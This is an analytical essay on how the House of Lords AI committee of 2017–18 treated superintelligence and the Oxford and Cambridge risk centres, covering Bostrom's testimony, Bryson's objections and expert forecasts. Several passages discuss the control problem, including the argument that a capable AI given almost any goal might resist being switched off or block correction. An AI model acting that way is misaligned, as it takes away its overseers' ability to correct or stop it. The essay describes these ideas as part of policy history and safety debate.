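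Bostrom made the most cautious predictions of the three about AI's effect on jobs. Hall expected repetitive jobs to go within 10 to 20 years, and Wooldridge, who called himself "more bullish than Nick" about driverless cars, thought they would be the norm within 20 years. Bostrom doubted that AI would be the main cause of job losses over the next ten years, since offshoring and online retail might matter more. He advised a general labour market policy that did not single out AI.

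Baroness Grender asked whether people would look back in 100 years and think that Britain had sold its health records on the cheap. Bostrom said that a company that only wants to train a program to read chest X-rays needs a large set of examples once, and the National Health Service's records may lose their value for this as other countries publish theirs. China had just put one or two million records online for free. But a company that wants to keep advising British patients needs continuing access to their records, which gives the health service bargaining power. He also suggested worrying less about getting the highest possible price and giving trusted partners access in return for better care and published research.

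Bostrom made the plea for a commitment to the common good when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation. In the middle of that answer, he turned briefly to the more distant future, mentioning "more radical visions" of what would follow if AI researchers achieved their aims, and a transition to "the machine intelligence era". This was as close as he came to FHI's main subject. He immediately added that it was "not relevant right now to AI systems", and nobody asked him what the visions were. Hall then recommended two Royal Society reports.

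### Ridley and the Warnock comparison

Ridley had told the committee earlier in the hour that he had enjoyed debating Bostrom in Mexico the year before. During the discussion of international cooperation, he quoted the suggestion in FHI's submission that the government begin with a commitment to AI "for the common good", which FHI thought would signal British leadership in governing the technology.

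Ridley compared this to the Warnock report on reproductive technology. He thought Britain had settled the ethical questions early and could then invite scientists to come and work under clear rules. He asked whether a country could "steal a march" by doing the same for AI.

Bostrom told the committee that Britain could "occupy the moral high ground" in AI, though he did not think anyone could work out all the ethics and put them in place. He said the country already had academics, himself included, who studied the social effects of AI, as well as a group at Cambridge and DeepMind, whose senior staff took these questions seriously. Many of the best researchers, he argued, wanted to work for responsible employers and for good purposes, so a country known for developing AI "responsibly, safely and ethically" would attract them, and its technical work would benefit too.

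Bostrom was probably right that the two cases differed. Warnock's committee examined a procedure that doctors were already carrying out, so it could set rules for particular acts. Nobody in 2017 knew what an advanced AI system would be like, and similar rules would have rested on guesses. Still, his answer fits poorly with the joint evidence of 2016, in which FHI and its partners had asked MPs for a "Warnock-Style" commission. A commission need not settle every question at once, and Bostrom could have accepted the comparison and asked for a standing body that would revise its advice as the technology changed.

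Instead, Bostrom accepted the part of it that suited Ridley, that good ethics could be good for business. This made the idea attractive to a committee interested in Britain's prospects, but it also changed the reason for committing to the common good. FHI had seen that commitment as a way to make a race to build powerful AI less dangerous, whereas Bostrom was now recommending it partly as a way to recruit talent. If a government makes the commitment to attract researchers, it has less reason to keep it when a rival offers them more money.

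### Why he said so little about the long term

Bostrom did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control during the hour, or his own book on the subject. The Entrepreneurs Network's complaint that he "didn't go into the risks" is a little unfair, given what he said about surveillance and weapons, but it is accurate about the risks FHI was best known for.

The ten-year limit in the opening question accounts for some of this. Bostrom referred to a ten-year span half a dozen times, and his answers about jobs and self-driving cars would have been different over fifty years. But the limit was not strict. The questions about what the government should do and about working with other countries had no time limit, and Grender had invited him to look back from a century ahead. Wooldridge, who was asked the same opening question, still predicted that within 50 years people's grandchildren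 would laugh at the idea of driving their own cars. A ten-year limit also left room for the subject on the evidence FHI itself used, because the one-in-ten chance that Cotton-Barratt had quoted to MPs fell largely within that period and surely deserved a mention.

The journalists who gave evidence next at the same sitting were asked the same opening question, and one of them did bring up extinction. Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, said he felt partly responsible for the hype, because Stephen Hawking had told him in an interview that AI was likely to kill everyone in 40 or 50 years. Cellan-Jones thought there was probably no need to worry about such things in the near term. The members therefore heard about extinction as an example of hype, after the witness best able to defend the idea had finished giving evidence.

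Clement-Jones said he thought the witnesses had seen the questions beforehand. The list in UK Parliament's *Do we know enough about AI* (2017) included the taxpayer's return on public data, ethics, work with other countries and media coverage. Bostrom may simply have prepared for the topics the committee wanted to hear about, but he also had time to decide where the long-term risk might fit. The bishop's question about ethics was open enough for him to allude to that risk, so he could have explained it there in two or three sentences.

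Three witnesses shared an hour, so Bostrom could not have gone through the argument of *Superintelligence* step by step. But he left the subject out entirely, though he had time for the details of Canadian research funding and the shelf life of medical data. With a couple of minutes left, the chairman asked each witness for the most important thing that should be done. Bostrom recommended learning from Canada, opening up government data responsibly, having people in government who understood the technology, and leading morally with a long-term vision. He did not mention research on controlling advanced systems.

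Bostrom's own choice is probably the main reason he did not repeat FHI's long-term concerns at the hearing. He never gave a reason there, so his motive can only be inferred. FHI had already put those concerns in writing, and he may have thought that was enough. He may also have judged that peers looking for practical advice would take him more seriously if he sounded practical. If so, this worked to the extent that the exchange was friendly and Ridley treated FHI's proposal as a serious idea. But a member who relied on the hearing could have come away thinking that Bostrom broadly agreed with Wooldridge about general AI.

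The committee's members share responsibility for the fact that nobody asked Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, whether general AI would be dangerous. Select committees base their hearings on written evidence, as Wooldridge recalled, and FHI's submission was explicit about the danger. Giddens came closest, but he asked whether general AI was possible. Ridley, who had debated with Bostrom and read FHI's evidence, asked about Britain's competitive position.

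### What he told Parliament the following summer

Bostrom did discuss the subject in Parliament on another occasion, at a meeting chaired by Martin Rees on how to make AI safe for humans. The meeting almost certainly took place on 19 July 2018, although the APPG for Future Generations dates it to 19 July 2017, the day of the Lords' call for evidence. Cambridge students created the group only in October 2017, as CSER (2018) reported when it was launched. CSER's account of the meeting gives the day as a Thursday, which 19 July was in 2018 but not in 2017. Joanna Bryson, who also spoke, dates her talk to 2018 in a note added to *250 words of advice on AI policy to the UK* (Bryson, 2017). The meeting therefore took place three months after the Lords committee had reported and could not have influenced the committee's questions or conclusions.

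Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House, spoke first. He expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems and to improve steadily, without a sudden leap. He worried that people would lose control by building systems so complex and interconnected that nobody could understand or secure them, but he did not think machines would seize control. His concern applies even if superintelligence is impossible.

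Felten's forecast was similar to what Wooldridge had told the Lords, but this time Bostrom disagreed openly. He said there was a very real chance that a superior general AI would emerge in the next few decades. He cited deep learning as evidence, in which a program learns from raw data without people first breaking the problem into parts and writing rules for each one. The same methods could therefore apply to a much wider range of problems.

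He then set out three challenges for policymakers. One was control. He argued that if people cannot make sure that arbitrarily powerful systems keep doing what they are meant to do, it is "virtually certain" that the systems will harm humanity sooner or later. He thought research on this received far too little money. Another was coordination between countries, which have a long record of using new technology to fight and oppress, and might now race each other for an advantage in AI. The last was that people might mistreat AI systems. He pointed out that most people accept that mice can suffer, yet nobody had criteria for deciding when a digital mind might deserve similar concern.

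All of this would have been relevant to the Lords inquiry, but it was easier to say at the meeting than at the hearing. The meeting's title was a question about safety, Bostrom had his own slot, and the speakers before him had just played down his main concern. He could also expect some sympathy, because the group had come about through work with CSER researchers. These differences make it seem likely that he would have spoken as plainly to the Lords if they had asked him directly, though they do not prove it.

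Shahar Avin of CSER, the last speaker, was more specific than Bostrom about what a government could do. He described four things it might try to govern. He said regulating algorithms was unlikely to work, because ideas spread. The hardware they run on was much easier to regulate, because a few countries have most of it, though governments knew too little about what it was being used for. They could also regulate data, where people already thought governments should do better, and influence how AI researchers are trained and employed. A department could have started on the hardware idea immediately by finding out who owned large computers and what they ran on them.

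### Bryson's objections

Bryson had spoken before Bostrom and afterwards published two corrections to his talk. The first concerned the limits on what any machine can work out. In her own talk Bryson had stressed that computation is physical and uses time, energy and space. Suppose a system can choose among *n* actions at each step and wants to plan *k* steps ahead. It has

*n*<sup>*k*</sup>

possible plans to consider. With 100 actions and two steps, that is 10,000 plans. With ten steps it is 100 million million million. She noted that there are more possible 35-move games of chess than atoms in the universe. No computer can search through all of these, so in her view an all-knowing machine is not a real threat and no single algorithm will solve all of AI.

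By Bryson's account, Bostrom replied that AlphaGo showed AI overcoming exactly this obstacle, with exponential progress. Bryson answered that progress at Go had been linear, and that anyone following the graphs could have predicted to within a few months when a program would beat the best humans. She said people were surprised because they had ignored the steady improvement until it reached a level they cared about. She pointed out that people design chess and Go to be enjoyable for human players, so it was unclear whether the same methods would work on problems nobody had designed. Her most important point, which she credited to Felten, was that engineers were not going to gather every human skill into a single system and give it the motives of an ape.

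The argument about search correctly rules out a machine that considers every possibility, but FHI's concern requires only one that searches much better than people do, and people face the same explosion of possibilities. AlphaGo, for example, did not examine every possible game. Her doubt about games was reasonable in 2018 but has weakened since, as AI systems have become good at work that, unlike games, was not designed to be fun, such as programming. The point about motives is harder to settle. Bostrom's argument does not require a machine with an ape's drives, because a machine given almost any goal might resist being switched off if that would stop it from reaching the goal. Neither speaker could know whether engineers would choose to build systems that pursue goals in this way.

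Bryson's other, angrier correction was to Bostrom's claim at the meeting that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years, at a few places such as Oxford and Berkeley. She called this false and said it drove her insane. Engineers had worked on the safety of software for decades, and her own doctorate, defended in 2001, was about engineering human-like AI systems that act in real time. A year later she published a paper at a symposium on safe learning agents.

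Bostrom and Bryson were partly talking about different things. Traditional safety engineering tries to ensure that a system meets its specification, while Bostrom worried that the specification itself might be wrong and that a very capable system might prevent anyone from correcting it. Bryson was right, though, that Bostrom's version left out a large body of relevant work. Their disagreement matters for policy. If AI safety is mainly a branch of engineering, a government can rely on existing tools such as inspection and legal liability. Bryson wanted companies to stay responsible for their products and warned against reducing their liability for systems they could not predict. If the control problem is new, those tools may still help, but someone also has to fund research that does not yet exist.

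### The visits to DeepMind and Cambridge

On 13 September 2017, four weeks before the first hearing, eight members of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence visited DeepMind's London offices and met its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee printed a note of the visit with its report. One of DeepMind's stated objectives was to develop the world's first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task. The members also heard that no one could fully comprehend what future systems might be able to do. They watched a program learn the arcade game Breakout over hundreds of games until it could win faster than a human player.

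Ridley, Giddens and the chairman were all on this visit, so when they questioned Bostrom they knew that a leading company a few miles away was trying to build the machine that Wooldridge thought was not in sight. The company's ambition is not evidence that it was close to succeeding.

The note does not mention keeping such a machine under control, or the research DeepMind had done with FHI on interrupting AI systems. The closest it comes to safety is a discussion of "blackboxing" as an important engineering problem. Under ethics, it lists DeepMind's role in creating the industry forum Partnership on AI, its plan to set up an internal ethics unit within a year, and an independent panel to review its health work. The note also records some discussion of a kite mark, a label to show that an AI product met an agreed standard. It is a short summary, and members may have discussed more than the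 clerks wrote down.

Six members travelled to Cambridge on 16 November, without Giddens or the Bishop of Oxford. They visited Microsoft's research laboratory and two start-ups before going to CFI. The Microsoft laboratory's director, Christopher Bishop, told them that AI was overhyped, though he thought software development was being transformed.

CFI's researchers on trust and transparency wanted systems that could recognise the limits of their own knowledge and warn their users. They also thought people should aim for AI that deserves trust, since scepticism is sometimes the right response to a system. Both ideas would be useful if very capable systems arrived, though neither depends on superintelligence.

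The literary scholar Sarah Dillon came nearest to FHI's concerns. She told the members that the real problem was systems that were incompetent, or whose values were "not sufficiently aligned to society", rather than malevolent machines. But she was mainly worried that AI would repeat the prejudices of the past, because a society's values are often unclear and the dominant ones tend to get copied. Her colleague Kanta Dihal discussed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which people often quote as a model for controlling machines. She pointed out that the laws usually go wrong in Asimov's stories. The stories illustrate the control problem, since a machine can follow an instruction exactly and still do something its makers never wanted.

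The three speakers on "bad actors", Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Kunz, had all contributed to AIC0150, which warned of catastrophic risk from future AI. In person they spoke about hackers, who could use AI to tailor fraudulent messages to many victims at once. They urged researchers to consider how others might misuse their work. They wanted countries to cooperate on AI but were not optimistic about international restrictions.

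Twelve days later the committee held a formal hearing on the misuse of AI and called experts from the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London. Nobody from CSER appeared at this or any other session, so its researchers never answered questions on the record. At the hearing, Ridley recalled "blood-curdling" presentations from 10 or 15 years earlier that predicted viruses would soon make computing impossible. That had not happened, and he wondered whether there was a lesson in it. Mark Briers of the Turing Institute agreed there was, but gave some of the credit to government bodies that had pushed major industries to improve their security. If he was right, the warnings may have looked exaggerated partly because people acted on them.

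The last presentation at Cambridge was about the kinds of intelligence found in nature. The speakers told members that there was no good way to measure intelligence in its various forms, and that there were no benchmarks for judging the progress of projects such as AlphaGo. A government that follows the advice to wait until advanced AI is closer needs some way to tell how close it is.

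## How the report set superintelligence aside

Researchers at Cambridge told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that nobody had a good way to measure the progress of AI. The committee nevertheless judged that progress on page 15 of its report, in the introductory chapter, and used its judgement to decide what the rest of the report would cover.

The House had asked the committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. From the outset, members asked themselves and their witnesses five questions, one of which was what the possible risks were and how to avoid them. Neither the remit nor the questions excluded machines that did not exist yet.

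Respondents offered dozens of definitions of AI. The committee adopted the one in the government's Industrial Strategy white paper of November 2017, which covers technologies able to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. It added that current systems can usually learn. AGI would fit this definition, since it could do every task of that kind.

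The committee then excluded AGI in paragraphs 14 to 16. It described AGI as a machine that could think with all the intellectual capacities of a human, or at least simulate them convincingly, and possibly surpass them. Narrow systems perform specific tasks within a limited range. The committee said that "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow AI unless it explicitly stated otherwise. It gave as reasons that narrow systems had progressed a great deal and would probably affect people's lives most, while there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. It cited only Michael Wooldridge's written evidence for the last claim.

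A nine-month inquiry has to leave things out, and a definition is a reasonable way to do it. But the committee discussed autonomous weapons while admitting that it had not explored them as thoroughly as a full inquiry would. It could have written something similar about AGI. Instead it offered a finding about the state of the science, which gave the impression that there was nothing to discuss.

The report's limit to narrow systems also affects how its later conclusions should be read. For example, the committee concluded that AI-specific regulation was not appropriate at this stage. Read strictly, this applies only to narrow systems, but a minister who went straight to the recommendations would not know that.

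In the same chapter, the committee compared AI to electricity, which had brought economic development, new risks of electrocution, and arguments over ownership and control. It expected AI to spread through society in a similar way. The comparison is sensible for narrow AI, but electricity does not pursue goals, so the comparison leaves out the danger that most worried the centres.

### Superintelligence as a matter of public opinion

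Superintelligence next comes up in chapter 2, on how the public understands AI. The chapter opens by contrasting the humanoid robots of popular culture with the duller reality. In paragraph 43, the committee reported that many AI researchers and others connected with AI development thought the public's view was too negative, and that they blamed Hollywood and inaccurate journalism. Witnesses also complained that such portrayals drew attention to still-remote threats, such as "superintelligent" AGI, and away from more immediate problems.

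A footnote attributes this complaint to John Naughton and Toby Walsh. Naughton was the technology columnist of the *Observer* and an emeritus professor at the Open University. Walsh was a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales who had organised an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons in August 2017.

By discussing superintelligence here, the committee treated it as a question of what people believed rather than what machines might do. The next paragraph reported witnesses' fears of a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops in the 1990s and 2000s. AI companies have good reason to worry about a backlash, but that worry doesn't show whether the danger is real.

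The disagreements that the committee printed were all about hype and trust. Two academics, Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič, blamed scientists who exaggerated AI's potential to win grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter thought researchers should do more to get the right stories into the press. Others warned against simply trying to build trust in AI, because some uses of it would not deserve trust. Nobody in the chapter argues that superintelligence might be a real problem, although FHI's evidence explicitly addressed long-term safety and Simon Beard's group had written about catastrophic risk.

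### The verdict in the summary

In paragraph 43, the committee reported what witnesses had told it, but in the summary it gave a similar view as its own. It wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It had discussed a world without work and the prospect of superintelligent machines, but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane", though still pressing.

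The committee spent thirteen paragraphs on the labour market, comparing estimates that between 10% and 50% of jobs in countries like Britain were at risk over the next 10 to 20 years. In the chapters on public understanding, data, industry, work and society, it discussed superintelligence only in the complaint in paragraph 43. Members may well have talked about the subject among themselves, but those chapters do not include the arguments.

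The verdict also partly reflects the definition of AI. If "AI" means narrow AI, its risks cannot include those of AGI, and the remaining risks will inevitably look more ordinary. The committee must have meant more than this, because it named superintelligent machines and contrasted them with the "real" risks. But in those chapters, its only support for the contrast was Wooldridge's point about progress and the complaint from Naughton and Walsh.

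Chapter 8, on risks, covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. The committee came closest to discussing loss of control in the section on liability, where it imagined an algorithm causing harm after it "learns and evolves of its own accord" and asked who should be legally responsible.

### Where the centres appear

The first hundred pages of the report run from the summary to the end of the discussion of criminal misuse. In them, the committee referred to general AI, superintelligence, Bostrom or one of the three centres in these places:

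| Place | Subject | What the committee wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, page 6 | Superintelligence | The real risks are more mundane |
| Page 8, footnote 9 | FHI and CSER | They helped to publish a report on malicious uses of AI, cited on fraudulent emails |
| Paragraph 6 | CFI | Members met its academics in Cambridge |
| Paragraphs 14–16 | AGI | A definition, the decision to exclude it, and "little to no progress" |
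| Paragraph 23 | General-purpose AI | A 1973 review doubted that it was achievable in the twentieth century, if at all |
| Paragraph 43 | Superintelligence and AGI | Witnesses called it remote and a distraction |
| Paragraphs 112 and 115 | CFI | Bias is hard to remove from algorithms, and more academic disciplines should help |
| Paragraph 163 | FHI | High pay in industry makes it hard for government and universities to recruit experts |
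| Paragraph 184, footnote 238 | Bostrom | AI lacks common sense |
| Paragraph 190 | CFI | An excellent example of collaboration between disciplines |
| Paragraph 260 | CFI | Algorithms could tailor political messages to individuals |
| Paragraph 321 | FHI | AI could automate fraudulent emails aimed at particular people |
| Paragraph 326 | CFI | Others could misuse AI research |

"Existential risk" appears in these pages only in CSER's name, and "extinction" does not appear. "Catastrophic" appears only in two web addresses, both for an essay on past AI forecasts by Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder of work on risks from AI. The appendices add a little, such as a note that DeepMind aimed to build a general-purpose learning machine.

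The committee cited FHI on salaries and fraudulent email, and Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, on what AI could not do. It treated CFI most favourably, mentioning it six times and complimenting it once. It did not cite AIC0150, the submission in which Beard's group wrote about catastrophic risk. It credited the Cambridge presentation on misuse to CFI researchers, although two of the three speakers worked at CSER.

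The committee did not state the centres' case for preparing early, or answer it, in any of these passages or in the summary. A peer or minister who read this far would learn that some witnesses found talk of superintelligence distracting, but not that others had given reasons for taking it seriously.

The committee treated forecasts about jobs differently, though they were also uncertain. It quoted Richard Susskind, an author on the future of the professions, who said that "there is no evidence from the future" and called many predictions of job losses entirely unreliable. It also quoted a witness with experience of call centres, who expected the number of people needed to deal with customers to fall by around 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The committee accepted that all such forecasts were speculative, but concluded that there was an urgent need to keep assessing how AI was developing in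 Britain and to work out policies in response. It also wrote that it would be "remiss" not to expect considerable change in employment over the next 100 years.

Economists can study how earlier machines changed employment, whereas nobody has ever observed an AGI, which is a good reason for more caution about AGI forecasts. But the committee could still have treated AGI as it treated jobs, in a single paragraph noting that witnesses disagreed, that nobody could give a date and that the government should keep watch. Huw Price had asked MPs for something close to this in 2016, and nothing Wooldridge told the Lords at the hearing conflicts with it.

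### Had there been any progress?

The sceptics had a better case than the committee's brief citations suggest, but their claims differed. Someone could believe that there has been no progress towards AGI without believing that it is far off, since a breakthrough might come suddenly. Someone who expects AGI fairly soon might still think that present harms deserve more attention.

Wooldridge, who had worked in AI for 25 years, made the claim about progress. According to the House of Lords transcript, Viscount Ridley was puzzled by it. He pointed out that the new programs did not need to be given a human expert's knowledge, so in a sense they could learn anything, and he asked how there could have been no progress in general AI. Wooldridge replied that all the real progress of the past decade had been on narrow tasks such as recognising faces. For such a task, a program can study a huge number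 of right and wrong examples and improve with repetition.

This was a strong argument in 2017, because a program trained to recognise faces could not go on to hold a conversation. Other evidence to the committee supported it. Witnesses said that computers were poor at applying what they had learned in one situation to an unrelated one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had warned that the deep learning revolution might be ending. The field also had a record of booms followed by disappointment, and the doubts in the 1973 review that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century had proved correct.

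Wooldridge used "general AI" to mean the dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could talk as the people in the room were talking. He called it a nebulous goal. He said he was "possibly" being provocative and that this was the kind of thing to discuss over a pint of beer. He also said that general AI was not in sight, but that this did not make it impossible.

Neither the committee's own definition of AGI nor FHI's concern requires consciousness. A machine that convincingly simulated human abilities would meet the definition, and a machine's actions could be dangerous whether or not it is aware of anything. If Wooldridge used the term in the same way in his written evidence, the committee applied a claim about conscious machines to machines that are merely very capable. The committee also left out the caution he had expressed when making the point in person.

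Lord Giddens told the hearing that Wooldridge's claim was "rather central" and important for how far AI would intrude into the job market. He was right that it was important, but no one there asked what it meant for safety.

Bostrom gave the centres' reply the following summer, when he pointed to the generality of deep learning at the meeting chaired by Martin Rees. The committee's own report had given this view some support, noting that DeepMind had successfully applied its Go-playing AI to chess, though it added that such transfers were mostly still difficult. Price's point about timing in his 2016 evidence also applies here. If AGI depends on an unknown number of conceptual advances, a decade without visible progress is a poor basis for predicting the next decade.

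Researchers at Google had already published one important advance in June 2017, the month the House appointed the committee. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind most of the language models that followed. Hardly anyone could have known then how influential it would be, so Wooldridge cannot be faulted for not mentioning it.

By late 2026, "little to no progress" was out of date. A single system could hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems, which is well beyond what the committee meant by narrow AI. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The best systems still lacked the full range of human abilities, so they were not AGI as the committee had defined it.

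### Was AGI far off?

The report presents Naughton and Walsh as witnesses who thought superintelligence remote. It paraphrases them together, without quoting either, and gives no dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that FHI staff helped to write, gives some idea of what "remote" meant to people in the field.

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance of its arrival to reach a given probability, and others how likely it was to arrive within a given number of years, because people tend to answer the two versions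 differently. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of its arrival within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

The survey also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, while 12% wanted it to give less.

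These figures should be treated with caution. Almost four in five of the researchers contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The answers also depended on the wording. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, but when asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds much the same, they put the 50% mark at 122 years. Researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. This inconsistency suggests that the respondents did not understand the subject well enough to forecast it.

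Still, "remote" is a fair word for something the typical researcher expected in 45 years, but not for something with a one-in-ten chance of happening within nine. A forecast this unreliable is no more trustworthy at 10% than at 50%, as a sceptic could point out, but that is a reason to admit ignorance about the date. It weakens confident claims that the date is far off as much as confident claims that it is soon.

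The centres' main reply was that how far off superintelligence is matters only relative to how long it takes to prepare for it. The committee accepted this kind of reasoning on other subjects. Jérôme Pesenti, who co-chaired the government's AI review with Hall, told it that Britain should be thinking of tens of thousands of PhD places within a decade, but could not get there quickly because the teachers had to be trained too. The committee recommended more funding for PhD places, knowing that they would not relieve the shortage for some years.

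### Did it distract from present harms?

The sceptics' most practical complaint was about distraction. Ministers and officials have limited time for AI, and newspapers have limited space. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the committee that an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks, so newspapers could make money from the more exciting stories. Meanwhile, people were already being harmed or put at risk. Investigations had found that software used by American courts commonly overestimated the chance that black defendants would reoffend and underestimated it for white defendants. A London hospital trust had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind the details of about 1.6 million patients. Someone who had to choose could reasonably work on these problems rather than on a machine that might arrive in 2062.

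The sceptics disagreed about which present problems deserved attention, though, and rejecting talk of extinction was no sign that a witness cared more about present harms. Wallace, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, put human extinction on a list of "hyperbolic fears" with little to no evidence behind them, but the same list included loss of privacy, bias and cataclysmic job losses. He also warned that overzealous data protection rules could limit the growth of AI companies. The committee disagreed with him about bias and privacy, and wrote about both at length.

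Wallace's test also works better for some of these fears than for others. An investigator can check court records for bias, but human extinction has not happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it did. The centres had to rely on argument and surveys of opinion, which are weaker kinds of evidence, and it was fair for the committee to treat them with caution. But dismissing future risks for lack of direct evidence would also have ruled out most of the committee's own discussion of jobs.

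The centres could answer the charge of distraction by pointing to their own work. Beard's group had put the distribution of AI's benefits ahead of catastrophe in its evidence, and Price had told members that CFI had to deal with both the short and the long term. CFI gave the committee useful material on biased algorithms and political manipulation, so an interest in the distant future had not stopped its researchers from noticing current problems. But one centre's example does not settle whether such an interest distracts ministers or the public, and the committee gave no evidence on that question either way.

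### What would have justified silence

If all three claims were true in 2018, the lack of progress would have been a reason to doubt that AGI was imminent. AGI's distance would have been a reason to give it low priority, but hardly a reason to leave it out unless preparation would be quick. The claim about distraction comes closest to justifying the omission, because it is the only one about how people should spend their time. It supports keeping the discussion short. It would justify leaving out the centres' case altogether only if even one paragraph on catastrophic risk, in a report of well over three hundred paragraphs, would have done more harm than good.

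The committee could have justified its silence on superintelligence with other arguments. It could have argued that AGI is impossible, as Giddens seemed inclined to believe, but Wooldridge, the committee's chosen authority, had expressly declined to say so. It could also have argued that nobody could do anything useful until AGI was closer. This was probably the best argument available, and Owen Cotton-Barratt had partly conceded it to MPs in 2016. If the committee had used it, the centres would at least have had an argument to respond to.

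The centres were worried about more than AGI. Beard's group had written about catastrophic risk, and a narrow system in charge of weapons or a power grid could cause a catastrophe. Such systems fell within the committee's subject by its own definition, so its doubts about AGI, even if justified, were no reason to leave out catastrophes of this kind.

### Criticism in April 2018

The Entrepreneurs Network criticised the omission the day after the report came out. It quoted the "mundane" passage and suggested that the Lords might be missing "the existential risk in the room". It cited Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates to argue that people who feared superintelligent machines were not simply fantasists. The argument relied on famous names, and none of the three was an AI researcher, but their concern and the complaint from a think tank focused on entrepreneurs show that the worry had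 spread well beyond Oxford and Cambridge.

It was less careful with the 2017 survey, introducing the researchers' forecasts as covering the next ten years although several of the dates it listed were decades away. It also wrote that 14% of experts believed AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile", without explaining where the figure came from. It described the field's overall mood more fairly, acknowledging that the average expert was not a doomsayer and that most expected positive effects, though they did not rule out a catastrophe.

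None of these slips affects its main point, that the Lords should keep an open mind about the long term. It suggested that they talk to their colleague Rees, who thought nobody knew where the boundary lay between what might happen and what would remain science fiction. It also allowed that the Lords might have left the subject for another report, which a different committee would have to write.

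## Which of the centres' concerns reached the recommendations

The committee left out the centres' main argument, but several of their other concerns appear in its conclusions. It is often hard to tell where these came from, because the committee usually footnoted what witnesses had told it but made its recommendations without naming a source. A proposal that resembles something from FHI or CSER may have come from them, from another witness or from the peers themselves.

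### Misuse of AI research

The centres' influence is easiest to see on misuse. In paragraph 321, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited FHI on spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to a particular person or organisation, usually to steal data or install harmful software. Criminals need time to write such emails, which limits how many people they can target, and FHI warned that AI could automate the work.

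When committee members visited Cambridge in November 2017, researchers there questioned whether scientists should publish everything they discover. They said AI researchers were often naive about how others might use their work, and suggested that around 1% of research was too open to misuse to publish. The committee noted that this went against the field's general preference for openness and put the idea to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute. Briers agreed that researchers had a duty to prevent "obvious misuse", but he preferred guidelines to firm rules. He gave the example of 3D printing, which people can use to make illegal guns but which has also led to major medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London took the same view. He pointed to "bug bounties", which software companies pay to people who report security flaws so that the companies can fix them before the public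 hears of them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a long report published three months later, examined how people might use AI deliberately to harm others. Its 26 authors included two of the Cambridge speakers, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh, as well as Joanna Bryson, who argued with Bostrom in Parliament that summer. Seven of the authors worked at FHI, four at CSER and three at the American company OpenAI.

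The work began with a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and continued with further research. It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. Its conclusions are expert judgements based on examples and invented scenarios, not measurements of how often such attacks happen. It left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

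Brundage and colleagues argued that AI could remove a trade-off in cyberattacks. A criminal can send a crude message to a million people or a convincing one to a few, because convincing messages take labour. If a program can do that labour, the criminal can send convincing messages to a million people. They expected AI to reduce the labour needed for existing attacks, to make new kinds possible, and to make attacks more precise and harder to trace. They applied this to physical attacks, such as a swarm of thousands of tiny drones that nobody could steer by hand, and to politics, where they expected more surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

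*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that others can use their work to do harm, let this influence what they study, and alert the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful use. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion. The paper also suggested, as a topic for further study, assessing the risks of some research before publication, which is close to what committee members had heard in Cambridge.

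The Lords report cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* once, in footnote 9. The footnote is attached to the report's opening, an imaginary day in a world full of AI. In it, the reader gets a request for bank login details that seems to come from a partner and perfectly imitates his writing style. The footnote explains that AI could make such attacks possible on a large scale. The committee's staff looked up the paper on 1 March 2018, twelve days before the House ordered the Lords report to be printed. The chapter on misuse was probably close to finished by then, which may be why it does not cite the paper.

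In paragraph 329 the committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI research only after applicants show an awareness of how others might misuse their work and describe the steps they would take to prevent misuse.

The concern behind this recommendation clearly owes something to the centres, since the committee cited FHI and the Cambridge researchers a page or two earlier. But none of the evidence cited in this passage proposes the committee's remedy, a condition on grants, and Brundage and colleagues mostly relied on researchers to change their own habits. The condition is firmer than the guidelines Briers wanted and milder than keeping papers secret. The University of Oxford's claim that FHI influenced the recommendation is therefore fair with regard to the concern, but it is unproven that FHI influenced the choice of remedy.

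The proposal was sensible and inexpensive, but it had an obvious gap because it would not apply to a company spending its own money. Members had seen at DeepMind that companies were doing a lot of advanced research. The proposal also covered only misuse. A scientist applying for funding to build a system that might escape human control could fill in the form honestly without mentioning that danger, because it doesn't involve misuse.

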